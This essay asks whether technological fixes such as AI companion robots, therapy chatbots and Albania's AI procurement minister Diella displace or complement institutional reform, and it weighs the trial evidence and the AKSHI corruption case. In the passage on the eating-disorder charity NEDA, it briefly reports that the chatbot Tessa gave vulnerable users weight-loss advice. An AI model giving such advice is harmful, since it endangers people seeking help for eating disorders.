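In 2023 Greg Olsen, who runs New York's Office for the Aging, announced that the social robot ElliQ had produced a 95% reduction in loneliness. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that the figure comes from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days. The paper describes no control group, and the sample excluded anyone who gave up within a month.

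It is also unclear whether 95% is the size of the fall in loneliness or the share of users who felt less lonely. Fierce Healthcare reports that 95% of participants in ElliQ's Washington State pilot reported reduced loneliness. Suppose all 107 people had rated their loneliness at 8 out of 10, and a month later 102 of them rated it at 7. Then 95% would be less lonely, but average loneliness would have fallen by only 12%.

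Broadbent and colleagues also report a survey of 173 users from several programmes, in which 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. ElliQ asked the questions, which may have encouraged favourable answers, and respondents had used it on more days than non-respondents. One of the paper's authors is the chief executive of ElliQ's maker, but Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and call for randomised trials comparing ElliQ with other remedies for loneliness. The University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting older people for a new study of ElliQ in October 2026 (UTMB, 2026).

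Hyodol's best-known figures have a similar weakness. The company studied about 1,230 users and found that the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7% and the share at high risk from loneliness by 24.7%. People tend to get a doll when they are doing badly, and some would have recovered anyway. Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old user, had become severely depressed after back surgery. Her doll may well have helped her, but she might also have improved over time without it.

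A few studies deal with this problem by using a control group. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly more in the half who got an AI care robot than in the other half. The same review includes a study of Hyodol in which the improvements were too small or too uneven to rule out chance. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* found four robot studies, all with encouraging results, including one that compared people given a robot parrot with a control group.

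AI companions probably comfort many of the people who keep them, but nobody knows how much. The evidence for phone calls from people is better. Kahlon and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 240 clients of a Texas meal-delivery charity to receive either regular calls from briefly trained young volunteers or no calls. After four weeks, loneliness on a 3-to-9 scale had fallen about one point more among those who got calls. The trial took place during the pandemic, when calls may have mattered more than usual. Still, calls are cheap and have stronger evidence behind them than the robot does, and 662 New Yorkers are waiting for them.

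### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran a larger trial with 981 ordinary adults. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether each person typed or talked to it and what kind of conversations they had. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, depended on it more emotionally and socialised less with other people.

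The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we also cannot tell how they would have felt without one.

By their own accounts, some older users go out more because of a companion robot, while others stay home to be with one. One Hyodol user in Seoul began going for walks because the doll nagged him. Yoon Jae-duk, who has a different robot, says conversations at the senior centre never last long, so he hurries home to talk to his robot. In New York, Martha Lipham skipped bingo night to stay in with ElliQ. Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness on Long Island, told WAMC that a robot could harm the social lives of extremely lonely people, who are already less inclined to talk to others. A county is also most likely to choose these people for the programme.

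### Chatbots for people waiting for therapy

Therapy is in short supply in England. The BBC reported in 2025 that about a million people were waiting for mental health care and that around 30 local NHS services were using Wysa, a chatbot that leads people through breathing exercises and techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. These services pay for Wysa, and patients can use it while they wait.

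The most prominent trial of an AI therapist tested a different system, Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model. Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

Users with depression reported large improvements, averaging 51% according to the researchers, but some of that improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference can be attributed to Therabot and is still a worthwhile effect. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when they saw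 danger, and a clinic would also have to pay someone to do this.

### Compared with what?

What a health service can learn from such a trial depends on the comparison group. Suppose depression scores fall by 3 points on a waiting list, 6 with a chatbot and 9 with a therapist. A trial against the waiting list would correctly find that the chatbot works, but only a trial against therapists would show that it works less well than they do, and how much patients would lose if a clinic replaced its therapists with it.

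Few trials compare a chatbot with a human therapist. In one, Spytska (2025) studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Half used a chatbot called Friend, and half saw a therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 45% and 50% on two standard scales in the therapist group, and by 30% and 35% in the chatbot group.

The therapists did better, but the chatbot achieved about two-thirds as much, and hardly any public service offers three sessions a week. A finance ministry would learn more from a trial that spent the same amount on each group. If $100,000 buys therapy for 50 people or a supervised chatbot for 2,000, the chatbot could help each patient much less and still relieve more suffering in total. Choosing the chatbot could also leave the 50 sickest people without the treatment they need, so such a trial would have to report their results separately.

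For someone already on a waiting list, using a chatbot until a therapist is available may be better than waiting without one. It may also lead some people to give up their place in the queue. That is a success if they have recovered, but if they have only become discouraged, the shorter list makes it look as though the clinic needs fewer staff.

### Has AI replaced a human service?

New York's budgets do not suggest that ElliQ has displaced funding for human care. In February 2025, when the robot was already in hundreds of homes, *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (Olsen, 2025) described a proposed $45 million for unmet needs as the largest investment in his agency's history. The Buffalo Criterion's *NYSOFA*, which reproduces the agency's statement, reports that the 2026–27 budget keeps $68 million for older people on waiting lists. Preve replies that earlier money is already paying for existing clients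 and that the governor proposed nothing for those now waiting. But she does not blame ElliQ, which she welcomed when the state introduced it, and her testimony asks for $5 million a year for technology alongside money for carers.

New York might have spent even more without ElliQ, but there is no sign that it would have. The robot programme is too small, and the waiting lists too visible, for ElliQ to have held spending down.

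The case closest to a chatbot directly replacing human staff is that of the National Eating Disorders Association, a charity in the United States. In 2023 it told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise, that it was closing the helpline. It planned to keep offering a chatbot called Tessa, NPR reported. Within days the charity took Tessa offline because the chatbot had given users weight-loss advice. The helpline still closed, so callers had neither. The charity said it was worried about legal liability as more callers were in crisis, so it might have closed the helpline even without a chatbot, though having one probably made the closure easier to announce.

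Chatbots can also bring people into human care. Habicht and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked for the company that makes the software, studied a chatbot that helps people refer themselves to NHS talking therapy. Referrals rose by 15% at clinics that adopted it, compared with 6% at similar clinics that did not, and they rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities. The extra referrals make the shortage of therapists more visible. Hyodol could do something similar, since users can agree to let it pass information about their mood, sleep and pain to welfare workers, but someone must then have time to visit.

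### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois restricted AI therapy in an August 2025 law rather than wait for better evidence. The law forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as analysing notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to patients as a therapist would. Each violation can carry a $10,000 penalty. The state's licensing department said the law would protect both patients and therapists' jobs.

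Nevada passed similar restrictions that year. Utah instead allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies can do with users' data. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 covers AI companions more generally. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Intuition Robotics already has ElliQ give some reminders of this kind. For example, it may answer "I love you" by saying that this makes its processor overheat.

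The Illinois law prevents a clinic from openly replacing its therapists with AI, but it does not pay for new ones. Someone in a rural county with no therapist can still confide in a general chatbot, which is not presented as therapy and which no clinician monitors. The law also offers a way to check whether AI therapy weakens demand for therapists. If it does, clinics in Illinois should eventually hire more therapists than similar clinics in neighbouring states that allow AI therapy.

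### Company for the rest of the week

The case for these tools is clearest for the hours that nobody could staff. If New York tripled its five weekly hours of hands-on care, a woman living alone would still spend more than 150 hours a week without a carer. No foreseeable budget would pay somebody to greet her every morning or listen to her at 3 a.m. It would have been cruel to tell Kim Young-bun, 79, to wait for a better welfare state. She said that before she got her doll, she talked so little that her mouth "almost felt stale".

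Some people would also turn down the human service. Bang said that people had hurt her and the doll never had. If a reform had sent her a human visitor, she would have turned the visitor away, at least at first.

The counterargument is that a tolerable substitute changes how much care other people think is enough. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Bang's doll, has seen such dolls ease depression but worries that families will visit less if they believe a device is looking after their parents. A reassured daughter may also stop calling the county office to ask why her mother has no visitor. Lonely people in their eighties seldom campaign for themselves, so their relatives' complaints matter a great deal.

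Having a companion robot could also make someone less likely to get a human visitor. New York's counties ask applicants how often they feel that nobody knows them well, and use the answers to decide who gets an ElliQ robot. If a county used the same questions to allocate visits, a person who felt better because of ElliQ would get lower priority. There is no evidence that any county does this, and counties could easily prevent it by disregarding the robot's effect when they allocate visits.

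Robots have not yet weakened the people best placed to demand more human care. ElliQ cannot wash or dress anyone, so Washington still needs its 80,000 care workers and has to bargain with their union. Therapists are more exposed because their work is largely conversation.

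## Albania's AI minister and the fight against procurement corruption

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella ("sun") as minister in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods and works with public money. He wanted AI to take over decisions from officials whom many Albanians distrust. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

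Albania was already trying a slower remedy for corruption, a 2016 justice reform that led to a new office of special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime, known as SPAK. In December 2025, three months after Diella's appointment, SPAK accused the heads of the agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders.

### Where bribery enters a tender

A tender is a competition for a public contract. A government office describes what it wants to buy, sets the most it will pay, and lists what bidders must prove about themselves. Companies submit bids, and a committee rejects those that do not qualify and picks a winner, often the cheapest of the rest. Losing bidders can complain to a review body. The winner does the work, and officials check it, pay for it and sometimes agree to change the contract.

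Suppose a ministry wants computers worth €1 million. An official asks three friendly companies for estimates, gets €1.9, €2 and €2.1 million, and sets the price ceiling at the average. The official also demands a certificate that only one of the three holds. An outsider bids €1.1 million, and the committee disqualifies it for lacking the certificate. The favoured company wins at €1.95 million, with paperwork that all looks correct, and pays the official out of the surplus.

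If the competition is harder to control, the company can instead bid €1 million, win honestly, and bribe someone to approve "additional work" a year later.

Something close to the first version can happen in Albania. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), a reprint from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, explains that officials set the price ceiling by averaging quotes from companies that may then bid for the contract, so those companies have a strong incentive to quote high.

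### What Diella had done by late 2026

The National Agency for the Information Society, or AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people find documents. When Rama made it a minister, he spoke of gradually transferring procurement decisions to it, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

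Diella's legal standing is weak. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* points out that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, which is why observers treat the post as symbolic. Parliament approved the new cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes, with the opposition boycotting, Fortune (2025) reports. But Rama holds direct responsibility for the AI minister, according to DW, so a human would still have to answer for any bid Diella turned down.

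By mid-November 2026 the government was only ready to start building the electronic procurement system in which Diella is supposed to work. Rama described the plan in a speech published on a government page, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble each bidder's file from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also help write specifications, calculate price ceilings and review bids. The text accompanying the speech says people will still make the decisions, which is a large retreat from the 2025 promise.

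The timetable has been optimistic too. In October the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected procurement to start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. In November Diella presented the new purchasing arrangements in a video message, and Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). After fourteen months as a minister, Diella had apparently not assessed any tenders.

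### The case against the agency's leaders

On 16 December 2025 SPAK announced measures against eight people. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were placed under house arrest, Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports. Prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led a criminal group that chose the winners of AKSHI's tenders in advance with the help of senior officials. Prosecutors have investigated 19 procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

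A company that Agasi founded in September 2023 reported revenue of 242.4 million lek (over €2 million) by the end of that year, and 95.7% of it was profit. Such a high margin is consistent with the allegations. Prosecutors suspect that the company existed mainly to issue invoices for work it had not done.

They also allege that in August 2025 men posing as anti-corruption investigators kidnapped a businessman who kept appealing against AKSHI's decisions. According to the Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* (2026), a commentary that quotes the case file, the men showed him a list of seven tenders and told him to withdraw his complaints or die. He called his company, which withdrew them, and a member of the procurement committee confirmed the withdrawal in the computer system.

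The table sets these allegations beside the government's plans for AI.

| Stage of the tender | What prosecutors allege at AKSHI | What the government plans |
|---|---|---|
| Price ceiling | Officials set it at several times the market price | Diella helps calculate it |
| Conditions for bidders | Officials demanded security clearances where nothing was secret | Diella helps write specifications |
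| Choice of winner | Committees disqualified cheaper bidders, and some companies took part only for show | Diella helps review bids, and people decide |
| Complaints | Kidnappers forced a rival to withdraw | No specific role announced |
| Payment | Contractors moved money out through fake invoices | The system traces funds from tender to invoice |

Karçanaj is charged with violating the equality of bidders as part of a structured criminal group, and with belonging to such a group. A court has since replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the authorities, according to *Skandali tek AKSHI/ Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026). Police arrested Beqiraj in France in July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Police in Albania arrested Agasi in August. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an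 appeal court later overturned part of the order.

In September the investigation expanded to include the head of Albania's intelligence service. She is under house arrest on suspicion of helping an offender and disclosing secrets, as *Nga tenderët e AKSHI-t te komunikimet me SHISH-in, si u zgjerua hetimi* (2026) reports.

Nobody has been convicted. Albanian prosecutors can charge suspects while still investigating and ask for a trial later. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that none of the accused had been indicted, and *Ermal Beqiri* (Myrta, 2026) still described the case as under investigation at the end of October. IntelliNews adds that the development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that Diella was procured corruptly. It is still a good reason to ask who will control the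 software.

### The slower remedy: judges, prosecutors and the European Union

In July 2016 Albania's parliament unanimously changed the constitution to rebuild the courts. Every judge and prosecutor had to explain where their wealth came from, disclose any links to organised crime and show that they could do the job. More than half of those examined lost their posts or resigned. As a result, the Constitutional Court went more than two years without enough judges to sit, and ordinary courts built up long backlogs. SPAK, which the reform had provided for, began work only at the end of 2019.

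SPAK has since brought cases that earlier prosecutors would hardly have dared to. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that in October 2025 SPAK announced charges against the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, over the tender for a €190 million road tunnel. In November 2026 SPAK sent a case against her and 27 others to court (Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026)). The allegations now cover about €400 million in public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026).

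Another case concerns a €128.2 million contract to build and run a waste incinerator for Tirana. In July 2026 SPAK asked the court to try 14 people and two companies. Prosecutors calculate that the contract generated €107 million between 2017 and 2023 and that only about €21 million of this went into construction, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Sends Tirana Incinerator Case to Trial* (2026). Courts had already convicted a former environment minister in related proceedings.

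The incinerator case also shows the weakness of relying on prosecutors, who arrived years after the money had gone. The best argument for Diella is that it would be useful to stop a bad contract before anyone signs it.

The European Union pushes Albania towards both. Albania hopes to join by 2030, and public procurement is among the negotiating topics that the EU opens first and closes last, so the government cannot easily finish these reforms early and then neglect them. In November 2025 EU officials credited the special prosecutors with good results against high-level corruption but found that corruption was still widespread in sensitive sectors. The Albanian Mechanism argues that the accession talks keep Rama from changing the law to weaken SPAK. If so, the prosecutors could be more vulnerable to such changes once Albania is a member.

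### What electronic procurement changed elsewhere

No one has measured the effect of an AI minister, but economists have studied the simpler step of moving tenders online. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) examines public works in India and Indonesia. Indian states and Indonesian provinces adopted electronic procurement at different times, so the study could compare changes in places with and without it.

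Under the old system, contractors often had to visit an office to collect documents and submit a bid, which gave officials and local rivals a chance to turn outsiders away. Once tenders were online, more of the winners came from outside the region where the work was done. Road quality improved in India, and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays, but neither government paid detectably less. Better roads at the same price are still a gain, and the study suggests that this gain came from letting in better contractors. There was little sign that officials' cost estimates had fallen.

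Ukraine's ProZorro system, which publishes tenders and bids, had broadly similar results. Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019) found some evidence of more bidders, savings and faster contracting after its introduction, but concluded that transparency alone was not enough.

These findings give much more reason to expect Diella to improve procurement by cutting paperwork than to expect it to end bribery. If it saves a small company from another town a week of collecting certificates, that company may bid, and it may do better work than the favoured local firm.

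Albania introduced electronic procurement in the mid-2000s, and the system won praise for increasing transparency and spreading contracts more widely (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Rama says that procedures without open competition fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year. He also says that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU.

The improvement may be real, but such figures would miss much of what prosecutors allege at AKSHI. A tender with one serious bidder and one sham bidder counts as having two bids. A complaint withdrawn because of a death threat looks the same in the records as one withdrawn voluntarily. Online bidding in India kept contractors from being turned away at the office, but no procurement system protects them from threats at home.

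AI could improve somewhat on the existing system by comparing every price ceiling with market prices, or by flagging an office that keeps demanding security clearances for ordinary work. But investigators had to search offices, trace a vehicle used in the kidnapping and watch secret recordings of meetings. A program that reads tender documents could have helped them decide where to look, if whoever ran it passed the warning on.

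### Did Diella draw attention or authority from the prosecutors?

From the start, critics have called Diella a distraction. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, describes it as a smokescreen for the embezzlement of public money. The Lowy Institute borrows the phrase "avatar democracy" to describe a display of accountability without the substance. Even Andreas Schieder, a friendly observer who follows Albania for the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that Diella was about "changing the perception" of public administration and procurement, and that it sent a strong signal to foreign investors.

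Diella certainly won Rama publicity that another procurement law would not have. It does not appear to have displaced the prosecutors' work, since there is no sign that anyone cut their budget, narrowed their powers, dropped a case or eased the EU's demands because of it. SPAK's file on AKSHI grew out of police reports going back to 2023, and the prosecutors still moved against Diella's makers after its appointment. Charter97 (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that Rama declined to judge the case before it was finished, and that Andy Hoxha, a specialist on the region at King's College London, noted that the government had not interfered in it.

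Other procurement reforms have continued. The government has approved a bill to bring the law further into line with EU rules, and a new central body is to buy for ministries. The UN's procurement office has agreed to give that body six months of technical help, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Nobody knows whether these changes would have come sooner if officials had not also been planning for an AI minister. So far Albania has pursued institutional reform and the AI minister at the same time, and SPAK has produced far more results than the AI minister has.

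The concern about authority is more serious for the future. AKSHI answers to the prime minister's office, and so, in effect, does Diella. If ministries come to rely on software that this office controls, one person could tilt hundreds of tenders at once by changing how the software calculates ceilings or ranks bids. Previously, a corrupt official had to rig them one by one. AKSHI's own case illustrates the risk of central buying. Because it bought computer systems for the police, the Treasury and the prisons, a handful of people could allegedly sell access to all of them.

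The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, though it has yet to set out in full how the system will oversee tenders. A log of every ceiling that Diella flagged and every official who overruled it would be excellent evidence for prosecutors if SPAK and losing bidders could see it without asking the prime minister's office. Without that access, a minister accused of rigging a contract could point out that the tender had passed Diella's checks, and prosecutors would have to disprove a result they could not examine.

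## The cases compared: when a fix displaces reform and when it helps

The table compares the eight cases. Farm machines have two rows because tomatoes and cotton had opposite results. The third column gives the effect on the reform, not how well the device worked.

| Technological fix | Reform at stake | Effect on the reform | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester | Higher farm wages after the bracero programme | Displacement, in part | Fairly strong |
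| Cotton picker | Federal welfare | Complement | Weak to moderate |
| Televised lessons in Mexico | Ordinary secondary schools | Perhaps delay in some towns, otherwise unknown | Weak |
| Free File and commercial tax software | A government filing service, and returns that the IRS fills in | Delay of about two decades for the service, unknown for IRS-filled returns | Fairly strong for the service |
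| Green defaults and other climate remedies | A carbon tax | Green defaults lowered support in experiments, effect on laws unknown | Fairly strong on opinion, very thin on laws |
| Bail risk scores | An end to cash bail | No detectable effect alone, possibly a complement in New Jersey | Moderate |
| Care robots in Japan | Better pay and more foreign care workers | No detectable effect so far | Weak |
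| AI companions and therapists | More carers, visitors and therapists | No detectable effect so far | Weak |
| Albania's AI minister | Independent prosecution of corruption | No detectable effect so far | Moderate, but for only fourteen months |

The best evidence that a fix held back a reform comes from the tomato harvester and tax software, neither of which depended on AI. The AI cases show no visible harm to reform, but most are only a few years old. Free File also looked like a success in its early years, when most of the delay to reform was still to come.

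The cases are not a random sample. People mostly study a fix because they already suspect a problem with it, so counting these cases will not show how often fixes displace reforms.

### Six conditions, and how well they hold

Politicians like cheap fixes, but a low price does not distinguish the fixes that held back a reform from those that did not. Free File, Kentucky's risk score and New York's ElliQ robots all cost the government little, and only Free File has clearly delayed a reform. A low price may matter more when the reform is expensive. Telesecundaria costs half as much per pupil as an ordinary school, which gives a poor state a good reason to keep it. But price does not explain every purchase, since New York pays more for a robot than for a friendly visitor.

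None of the cases establishes that a fix satisfies the people best able to complain, though it may be true in some of them. Many American taxpayers would let the IRS do their returns even if their usual software were free. Nobody has measured whether Mexican parents stopped campaigning once they had a telesecundaria, or whether the children of ElliQ users call the county less often.

Overestimating a fix does harm when somebody acts on the estimate. People in the green-default experiments gave up the carbon tax partly because they thought the default would work about as well. Japanese officials subtracted labour savings in food service from the places for foreign workers before anyone had achieved those savings. Albania's prime minister made a far more extravagant promise about tenders, but the prosecutors carried on as before. A fix can also displace a reform without anyone overestimating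 it, as happened when the tomato harvester undercut the wage reform because it worked.

The evidence for the condition that someone profits from keeping the fix comes mainly from tax software. Telesecundaria has lasted since 1968 with no company like Intuit behind it. In California, bail bond companies fought a law that would have introduced risk scores, because it would also have abolished their business. A better condition to check is therefore whether a business depends on the problem, even if it doesn't sell the fix. The tax software companies depended on the problem and also sold the fix.

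A fix is also supposed to be more dangerous when a government adopts it without changing the law or setting an end date. Kentucky changed its law but left judges free to require money bail, an option that New Jersey largely removed and Illinois removed entirely. Changing the law seems to help if the change removes the old practice, though the evidence for this comes only from bail. End dates have done less, since the government keeps renewing Free File's agreements when they expire.

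In most of the cases, a fix harms a reform when it weakens the reform's supporters more than its opponents. The contrast between the two farm machines suggested this, and Free File also fits because it weakened the IRS and protected the companies' revenue. But Washington's care workers have kept their leverage.

This condition can easily become circular, since the supporters of a failed reform always look weak afterwards. Before the fix arrives, an analyst therefore has to list the people the reform depends on, then check later whether they lose jobs, money or votes. If the reform is more publicly funded therapy, the list would include therapists, patients' families and the charities that lobby for them.

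### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

In a *Nature* article of December 2008, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson asked which social problems a technology is likely to solve. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their answer, which compares vaccinating children with teaching them to read. They proposed three rules:

1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does nearly all the work of preventing a disease, so it succeeds even where health care is badly organised.
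2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists, as vaccine research has done for two centuries.

Reading lessons satisfy none of these rules. They depend on the teacher, the child and the school, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that the lessons had become more effective over a century. They wrote that where the rules are not met, governments should present research as a long-term gamble, not as a solution.

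Tax software meets all three rules. It contains the arithmetic and the law, a return is usually either right or wrong, and each year's version builds on the last. The tomato harvester also meets them if the problem is defined as getting tomatoes out of a field. A bail score fails the rule about cause and effect because it informs judges without changing their reasons for caution. Diella fails the same rule because it can check documents but cannot stop a kidnapping. ElliQ falls short on clear criteria because New York's 95% figure could mean two quite different things.

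The rules therefore sort the cases fairly well by whether the device worked, but they do not identify the fixes that hold back reform. The two fixes with the best evidence against them satisfy the rules most fully. This makes sense because growers and taxpayers would not have relied on machines or software that failed.

Displacing a reform is not always a loss, though. Vaccines have succeeded despite what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". They may have made that system's failings easier to live with, but nobody would withhold them to pressure Congress into reforming it.

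Even vaccines depend on people's willingness to take them. Issues in Science and Technology (2021) quotes Francis Collins, then retiring as head of the US National Institutes of Health, as saying he had never imagined that 60 million Americans would still be passing up the Covid-19 vaccines. He thought the country might have underinvested in research on human behaviour.

The rules are also an uncertain guide to the future. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, a blog post about the article, reports that Sarewitz and Nelson favored research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become cheap and spread around the world, while air capture still operates on a tiny scale. Their recommendation did not account for mitigation deterrence.

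Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard design to work from. They recommend using the rules to screen out poor options. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the scores into one measure of promise. A zero on any rule makes the total zero, so a technology scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0 drops out. This veto might well have eliminated Volta's battery, their own example of progress that did not depend on the rules.

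### Technological shortcuts in the 1970s

In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (1973), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his student Richard Remp studied four "technological shortcuts": methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for drunk driving, and gun control for crime. They considered only measures that did not require psychotherapy, total planning, revolution or very large new resources, and they reviewed evaluations of each one. The complaint that such fixes treat symptoms and ignore causes was already familiar, and they answered it by examining the main alternatives. According to their publisher, they concluded that technology might be the answer to such problems.

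Their list shows how loosely people applied the idea of a technological shortcut. Gun control is a change in the law, so it counts as an institutional reform under the definition used for the eight cases. A breath analyser complements institutional reform, because police can do little with a reading unless a law sets a limit.

Methadone is closer to a pure fix, but even a fix that works may need as much political defence as a reform. *Drugs and Drug Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes methadone as amply proven but still politically controversial.

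Comparing a shortcut with its alternatives is a good way to test the complaint about symptoms. The comparison favours Telesecundaria, since the alternative was to find specialist teachers for thousands of villages, and the bed sensors in Japanese care homes, since a large pay rise for care workers would be very expensive. But the argument for a shortcut is much weaker when the deeper remedy is cheap. This counts against using ElliQ in place of friendly visits and phone calls, which cost New York less if it can find the volunteers.

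### Do companies promote personal remedies to avoid regulation?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent much of their careers designing ways to help individuals make better choices, and came to think this was a mistake. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), they distinguish between helping people do better under the existing rules (the i-frame, for "individual") and changing the rules (the s-frame, for "system"). A calorie-counting app belongs to the i-frame, and a sugar tax to the s-frame.

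They describe a pattern in which companies that benefit from the existing rules tell the public that a problem comes from individual choices. Behavioural scientists then design aids for individuals, and politicians hope these will spare them from having to impose a tax or regulation. The aids achieve little, while the companies lobby hard over the rules because they know rules matter more.

The oil company BP is their best-known example. In the early 2000s, it promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and nearly 300,000 people used its online calculator in 2004. Pensions are another example. American finance companies encourage workers to save more, and they fund research on how to persuade them. Australia, which once had even lower retirement savings than the United States, required employers and workers to contribute and banned most early withdrawals. It is now among the countries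 better prepared for retirement.

Their evidence that individual remedies achieve little is strong. In 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Most of the difference arose because journals are more likely to publish striking results.

The evidence that such remedies weaken support for regulation is more mixed. Besides the green-default experiments, Chater and Loewenstein cite a study in Japan that asked randomly chosen households to report what they did to save energy. Those households supported a carbon tax less than others, especially if they reported doing a lot. A review of many studies also found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for policy.

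In *The real world of policymaking*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges and has worked in the White House, rejects the argument that remedies aimed at individuals displace reform. He worked on well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which such a remedy stopped a reform. He thinks these remedies are more likely to alert people to a problem and so build support for regulation. He also doubts that anyone could blame the lack of a carbon tax on BP's calculator, and points out that Congress passed a large climate law in 2022 even though behavioural scientists had not given up on nudges.

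Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, reply that other senior policymakers have told them of cases where the promise of a nudge did weaken support for a larger reform. They worry that politicians have "overbought" nudges in the hope of avoiding harder decisions, though they do not consider nudges a main cause of slow climate policy. They accept that nudges and larger reforms can work together, as cigarette warnings do with tobacco taxes and smoking bans.

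Sunstein's experience is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reform dropped in an early meeting never reaches the official who reviews regulations. But he is right that a survey cannot show what a legislature would have done, and private conversations with unnamed policymakers do not settle that question either.

Nudges have also led to laws. In December 2022, for example, Congress required most new workplace retirement plans to enrol employees automatically, an idea that behavioural scientists had tested for years. Chater and Loewenstein, however, consider automatic enrolment far too small a change to repair the American pension system.

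Free File comes closest to the case that Sunstein has never seen, even though it was not a nudge, because the IRS promised in writing not to compete. Chater and Loewenstein's argument is convincing when there are documents like these, but it is only a reasonable suspicion when the evidence is an advertising campaign and a law that was never passed.

### AI and the reform of government

The dispute over AI in government is partly about whether an AI programme can itself be a reform. Large and Wain (2026) argue that it can in *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. They report that spending and other inputs to British public services rose by almost 25% between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by 14%. By those figures, each unit of input produced about 9% less, though they also put the fall in public-sector productivity at 3%. They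 conclude that services need too many people to do more work.

Large and Wain propose a digital identity for every citizen, shared national platforms for services such as health, and a system that uses live data to spot problems early. Funding would go to the tools and methods that work instead of staying in fixed institutional budgets. Changing budgets and responsibilities is institutional reform, and AI would complement it. Large and Wain say they do not want to bolt technology "onto crumbling foundations".

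The risk is that a government will do only the easy part. A minister can buy a chatbot this year, whereas moving money between hospitals and councils takes years of argument. The paper's promise of more capacity without higher labour costs may appeal most to governments that want to avoid hiring. In England, 418,029 people are waiting for a social care assessment, for care to begin or for a review. AI might clear the assessments quickly, but those who qualified would still need somebody to help them wash and dress.

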